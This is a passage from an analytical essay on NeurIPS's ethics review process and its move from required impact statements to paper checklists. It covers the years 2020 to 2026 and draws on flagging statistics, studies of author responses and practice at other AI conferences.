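| 2024 | 17,491 | 377 | 958 (5.5%) | – |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 641 | – | – |

Bengio and colleagues, who chaired the conference's ethics review and its programme in 2021, described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". They dropped the 2020 filter and sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even the technically weak ones, so that all the authors could learn something. Most ethics reviewers who found a problem asked the authors to discuss it. Some wanted more experiments, a different dataset, or limits on who could get the code, which is close to what PAI had proposed.

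NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight got in. It rejected one because the authors could not realistically have made the changes in time. The datasets track, which joined the process late, rejected another partly for ethical reasons. NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, or about 42, so it rejected on ethical grounds only about one in 43 of those that might otherwise have got in, compared with four of 13 the year before. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the organisers meant what they said about education.

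The chairs had more trouble identifying which papers needed ethics review. Among the flagged papers with two ethics reviews, neither reviewer saw an ethical issue in 35%, and the two disagreed about whether there was one in another 26%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers just because they disliked them. Others had flagged plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as an issue for ethics review. The chairs also searched for terms such as the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn, and found papers that nobody had flagged.

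An experiment that year showed that whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who reviewed it. NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees did better than chance, but different reviewers would not have flagged most of these papers. Prunkl and colleagues had warned that even IRBs, which have a narrower task and much more experience, vary a lot in their decisions.

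False flags were still common in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues, the ethics review chairs, counted 419 flagged papers in the main track, 115 of them flagged without any specific concern. They checked these 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. In the datasets track, they confirmed problems in 31 of 81 flagged papers and considered four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. *NeurIPS 2023 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Poland, Chen and Mackey, 2023) reports that two papers were rejected in 2022 for ethical problems that could not be fixed in time. The 2020 call for papers had said that ethical issues alone could justify rejecting a sound paper, but people were still asking in 2022 whether they could.

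From 2023, technical reviewers in the main track had to name at least one area of concern. In its report for that year, NeurIPS (2023) welcomed a fall in flagged datasets papers from 112 to 107 while submissions more than doubled, and inferred that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But the 2022 chairs had counted 81 such papers, in which case 107 would be a rise. The rate fell on either count, though reviewers may have become less inclined to flag papers, or the new submissions may have been less sensitive. In 2024 the overall rate rose to its highest level so far, with 958 papers flagged (NeurIPS, 2024). If each needed two reviews, as in 2021, the 377 ethics reviewers would have had about five each, the most that NeurIPS had asked of them. NeurIPS (2025) listed 641 ethics reviewers for the following conference.

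Screening the flags before assigning reviewers would save much of this effort. In 2021 NAACL's ethics chairs asked technical reviewers to justify unexplained flags or withdraw them, which helped reduce the number of flagged papers from 156 to 113. NAACL's parent body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), screened out a larger share in 2024. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the chairs chose only 75 of 391 flagged papers for full review. They reported decisions on 56 of those, and only one had no issue. Screening can't recover papers that nobody flags, so NeurIPS would still need its keyword searches.

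In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes a "second round of review" that is "not a disciplinary or punitive process". Ethics reviewers take up to five papers each and recommend changes, while the technical reviewers and chairs alone decide on acceptance. The chairs may still reject a paper for a gross violation of the conference's code of ethics. They describe this as rare, and in past cases they invited the authors to revise and resubmit. Ethics reviewers therefore have less power than Littman described in 2020, when a flagged paper needed their approval. The process also differs from PAI's sixth recommendation, because the reviewers mainly help authors improve papers and have no special procedure for work that may be too dangerous to publish in full.

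Evidence that the reviews educate anyone is limited. In 2021 authors replied to 140 of 452 ethics reviews (31%), and Bengio and colleagues say some significantly improved their papers. Other researchers could also learn from these exchanges, but NeurIPS lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. The 2022 chairs saw a clear educational benefit in publishing reviews, but feared that this could draw unhelpful public attention to papers still under review.

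## From required statement to checklist

In March 2021, three months after the workshop, NeurIPS announced that it would no longer require a separate impact statement. Authors would instead complete a paper checklist, with questions on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. NeurIPS still encouraged them to discuss the harm their work might do, and one of the questions was whether they had.

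### Why the organisers changed the rule

The four programme chairs gave their reasons in a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). They say they read authors' feedback on the 2020 conference, talked to researchers in and outside the field, and listened to the discussions at the workshop. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The workshop therefore had some influence on policy, although the chairs do not say which of its arguments persuaded them.

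NeurIPS also wanted authors to think about these matters earlier, so it put the checklist into the paper template, where they would see the questions while drafting. This was a sensible response to the complaint that authors had written their 2020 statements at the last minute. But most researchers open a conference template when they already have results. At that stage they can add an experiment or a warning but are unlikely to choose a different project.

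Authors could now discuss harm anywhere in the paper. Unlike the 2020 statement, this discussion counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and urged authors to use the extra space for societal impact. Authors could still use it for another experiment, and they had good reason to, because the conference rejects most submissions.

The 2021 question covered only negative impacts, which was an improvement because authors already advertised the benefits. The chairs' examples included disinformation, surveillance and the environmental cost of training huge models. ICML, another large machine learning conference, later based its own guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist and asked authors whether they had discussed "any potential negative societal impacts" of their work.

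Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and could add a short justification. The chairs preferred "yes" but said that "no" was fine in some cases and not a reason for rejection. They promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about harm.

### One paper under both rules

Suppose a team trains a system to judge from a webcam how tired someone is. The researchers film 200 volunteers and hope the system will warn lorry drivers before they fall asleep. A call centre could also use it to discipline staff who look tired, and the system might misjudge people whose eyelids naturally droop.

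In 2020 the team would have had to write a section on the good and bad effects of its work. It could have written a page about road safety and workplace monitoring without losing space for its results. Reviewers could not have penalized it for writing only two vague sentences, but it would have had to write something.

In 2021 the team could answer the impact question "yes" or "no", depending on whether it had discussed the harm somewhere within the nine pages. If it had not, it could truthfully answer "no" without adding a discussion. The question is about the paper's contents, so an author can answer it correctly without thinking about call centres.

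But the team had to answer questions that the 2020 rule left authors to raise themselves, such as whether an IRB had approved the filming. In 2020, a team could have written a thoughtful statement about lorry drivers and forgotten to mention the volunteers. The checklist made such omissions harder, so it was better suited to harms in the research process than to downstream consequences.

Partnership on AI's white paper, published two months after the announcement, called the checklist a positive step. The checklist was a step forward for research practice in general, but it fell short of the white paper's fifth recommendation because authors could still leave out consequences.

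Letting authors put the discussion anywhere also caused problems for readers. Bengio and colleagues found that the checklist's pointers to relevant passages "were not enough" for the 2021 ethics reviewers, and acknowledged that separate sections on impact and limitations make the reviewers' job easier.

### What authors did when they had a choice

For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the papers NeurIPS published in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and found a discussion of impact in 768 papers, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of papers had contained more than an opt-out.

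A search for phrases can miss a discussion that uses other words. To check for this, the researchers read 12 of the 1,566 papers in which the search had found nothing, and none of the 12 discussed societal impact. With a sample this small, the search could still have missed discussions in up to about 22% of those papers, or roughly 345. Even then, fewer than half of all papers would have discussed their impact.

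NeurIPS had changed several things at once, so the fall may be partly due to the page limit or the narrower question. The page limit may also explain why the discussions were a little shorter, with a median of 113 words in the main text compared with 136 in 2020. The median might have been expected to rise, since authors with little to say could now skip the discussion.

Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 discussions and found that authors often described harm as somebody else's doing. Authors wrote about malicious users in 14% of the sample, usually people who would make deepfakes or spy on others, and warned about using the method outside its intended conditions in 18%. Some left it to practitioners to take "caution" or "care", with little advice on how, and others left the problem to future research.

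Some authors argued that their paper had the same problems as every other paper in its area. One team working on clustering, which sorts data into groups, acknowledged general issues with fairness and privacy but did not expect their work to add to them. Liu and colleagues see this argument as passing on responsibility. The argument may also be true, in which case Partnership on AI's rule of proportion would allow a brief answer with a citation.

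Only 11% of the 231 discussions proposed a way to reduce the harm, and just five described one that the authors had already carried out. In one of the five, the authors worried about the energy needed to train large models and pointed to their own more efficient algorithm, which was presumably the purpose of the paper.

Liu and colleagues suspect that writing such a statement can backfire, because authors who explain that the effects are outside their control may come to believe it more firmly. They have no evidence of what authors believed before or after writing the statements. They have stronger support for their finding that even authors who chose to discuss harm rarely treated it as something they could address.

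### How authors answered ethics reviewers

The same study covers 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021. These were all the publicly available reviews, so the 50 papers include every accepted paper that had an ethics review but very few of the rejected ones.

About 70% of the reviews raised matters that no simple rule could settle, such as bias, surveillance or the use of a dubious dataset. Another 22% were about policy, for example missing information on ethical approval. Reviewers recommended adding material in two thirds of the reviews and removing something in only six. In one of those six, the reviewer recommended dropping an experiment that predicted whether people were attractive. Reviewers asked for a better account of the problem in 51% of reviews, and for steps to reduce the harm in 27%.

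Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and when those reviews included suggestions, they were always willing to accept at least some. One team agreed to replace a dataset of small images that its creators had withdrawn, and explained that it had used the dataset only because an earlier conference paper had. This is a good example of what ethics review can do, since the team does not seem to have been attached to the dataset and a reviewer's comment was enough to make them change it.

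Other replies were more defensive. In 15 of the 56, authors pointed to the benefits of their work, and in 12 they limited the situations in which anyone should use it. One team hoped other researchers would use its model but did not want it used in a product. Writing such a sentence takes the authors no effort and is unlikely to stop a company from using the model that way.

The willingness to accept suggestions is encouraging but not surprising, since the authors were writing to people who could still influence whether NeurIPS accepted their paper. Nobody checked before acceptance that the authors had made the changes, except for the few papers that NeurIPS accepted conditionally. The sample is also more favourable than the full set of ethics reviews that year, since 58% of the sampled reviews got a reply, compared with 31% overall.

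### The rules up to 2026

The checklist was compulsory from the start, but NeurIPS kept changing where authors put it and who could read it. In its 2021 and 2022 calls for papers, NeurIPS told authors to put the checklist after the references in the submitted paper. In 2021 the organisers encouraged, but did not require, authors to publish their answers if their papers were accepted.

For 2023, NeurIPS moved the checklist out of the paper and into OpenReview, the website that handles submissions and reviews. Authors did not need to include it in the final version, so readers will not find the answers in that year's papers. In its 2024 call for papers, NeurIPS put the checklist back into the submitted paper.

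That year NeurIPS also offered authors a free check of their answers by a language model. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes this as a low-risk use, in which only the authors see the results. Such a tool could flag a "yes" answer when the paper contains no discussion to support it. Recognizing that a discussion has missed the most important harm is harder, and human reviewers have trouble with that too.

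NeurIPS was not always consistent about how much it expected. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* said that submissions "are expected to include a discussion" of negative impacts, but that year's FAQ for authors said only that they should consider such impacts and "may include" a discussion. A reviewer could therefore expect a discussion that authors had been told was optional. NeurIPS repeated the milder advice to authors in 2024 and 2026, and in 2025 it again told them that they did not need a section called "broader impacts".

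NeurIPS's 2026 checklist template is the strictest version. NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, and publishes the final answers with the paper. Authors may still answer "N/A", but must justify every answer in a sentence or two. The impact question now covers "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts", as in 2020.

| | 2020 statement | 2021 checklist | 2026 checklist |
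|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts covered | Positive and negative | Negative | Positive and negative |
| Space for the discussion | Outside the page limit | Within nine pages | Within nine pages |
| If it does not apply | Authors may use a standard sentence | "n/a", no reason needed | "N/A" with a short reason |
| Can readers see it? | Yes | If the authors choose | Yes |
| If authors leave it out | No penalty in review | Possible rejection without review | Rejection without review |

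The last two rows cover the statement in 2020 and the checklist in later years. In 2026, a paper can still omit any discussion of impact, as long as its authors answer the checklist question.

Authors who answer "No" or "N/A" to the impact question must explain why their work has no societal impact or why they have not discussed it. The team with the webcam would therefore have to publish a reason for ignoring workplace monitoring, which is probably harder to write than a sentence about it. The guidance also encourages authors to consider what happens when the technology works as intended, when it is used as intended but gives wrong results, and when someone misuses it. For the webcam system, examples could be a call centre that monitors its staff, a driver whom the system wrongly reports as tired, and a stalker using it.

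NeurIPS does not expect theorists to trace every remote consequence. Someone who improves the quality of generated images should mention deepfakes, but someone who finds a faster way to train any neural network need not. Partnership on AI made much the same distinction.

Some of the old ambiguity remains. In April 2026, the checklist guidelines on the NeurIPS website still asked only about negative impacts, and only "if appropriate for the scope and focus" of the paper, and they described the justifications as optional. Authors fill in the template, so its wording probably matters more. In either version, a "no" is generally not a reason to reject a paper, although reviewers take the checklist into account. NeurIPS now makes sure that authors answer but does much less to ensure the quality of their answers.

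### Practice at other conferences

The main conferences on language technology share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which has its own checklist. Authors must give the section where the information appears if they answer "yes", and a reason if they answer "no". ACL Rolling Review rejects papers without review if their authors systematically fail to do this. Its *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) said that misleading answers can also lead to rejection without review, and announced that the conferences would begin to publish the completed checklists.

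In ACL Rolling Review, a section on ethical considerations is optional and does not count towards the page limit. This seems better than the NeurIPS arrangement, in which each sentence about harm leaves less room to describe the method.

Other venues had chosen narrower rules by the end of 2022. ICLR made authors read and acknowledge a code of ethics but expected them to discuss ethics only when necessary. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* asked for an impact statement only when a paper involved identifying or detecting people, including through data on their behaviour or income. The journal's rule spares most authors from writing a statement, but it would not cover a paper on making chemical weapons.

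### The 2022 comment and the case for starting voluntarily

These descriptions of ICLR and the journal come from *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Campbell, Ashurst and Joelle Pineau of Meta were among its eleven authors. The comment uses "ethics review" broadly, to include impact statements and checklists, and makes three recommendations.

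Srikumar and colleagues want more research on what these practices achieve. They say organisers should first state what a requirement is for, then survey authors and reviewers and publish the results. As a preliminary measure, they suggest whether researchers become more explicit about the downsides of their work. NeurIPS did worse on this measure after 2020, if one simply counts the papers that discuss impact at all. But the measure can't distinguish authors who thought about a harm from those who copied a sentence about it, and Srikumar and colleagues themselves worry about "a box-ticking endeavour".

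They also call for places where organisers, editors, funders and people outside the field can compare experiences and debate norms. Their historical examples are the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA, and the Bermuda meetings of the 1990s on sharing genomic data. More modestly, they suggest an annual workshop at a leading AI conference. The 2020 workshop is some evidence that this can work, since the checklist's designers listened to it.

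Finally, they want more conferences to experiment, especially those in areas close to policing, employment and healthcare. They found it odd that NeurIPS, which mostly publishes methods and theory, had acted before the leading computer vision conferences. But Bengio and colleagues had listed CVPR, one of those conferences, among the venues already taking steps.

Srikumar and colleagues suggest that a venue may find it easier to begin with a voluntary process. Authors and reviewers could get used to it, organisers could learn what helps, and nobody would have a reason to game it. This is more cautious than the white paper's call for a requirement, but the two are compatible if the voluntary period is a trial. Starting with a voluntary process also fits Campbell's warning at Oxford about a backlash against mandates.

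A voluntary process mostly reaches people who are already interested. Researchers who see consequences as somebody else's responsibility are the least likely to volunteer, so organisers would learn little about them from the trial. Liu and colleagues found no discussion of consequences in two thirds of NeurIPS papers from 2021, and readers can't tell from those papers whether the researchers had considered the question.

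A mandate gets an answer from everyone, but many of the answers will be poor, as they were in 2020. A voluntary year or two seems reasonable for a conference that is new to this, provided the organisers decide in advance what they want to find out and when the trial will end. After that, it makes sense to require a short answer from everyone and a longer one from authors whose work could cause harm in an obvious way.
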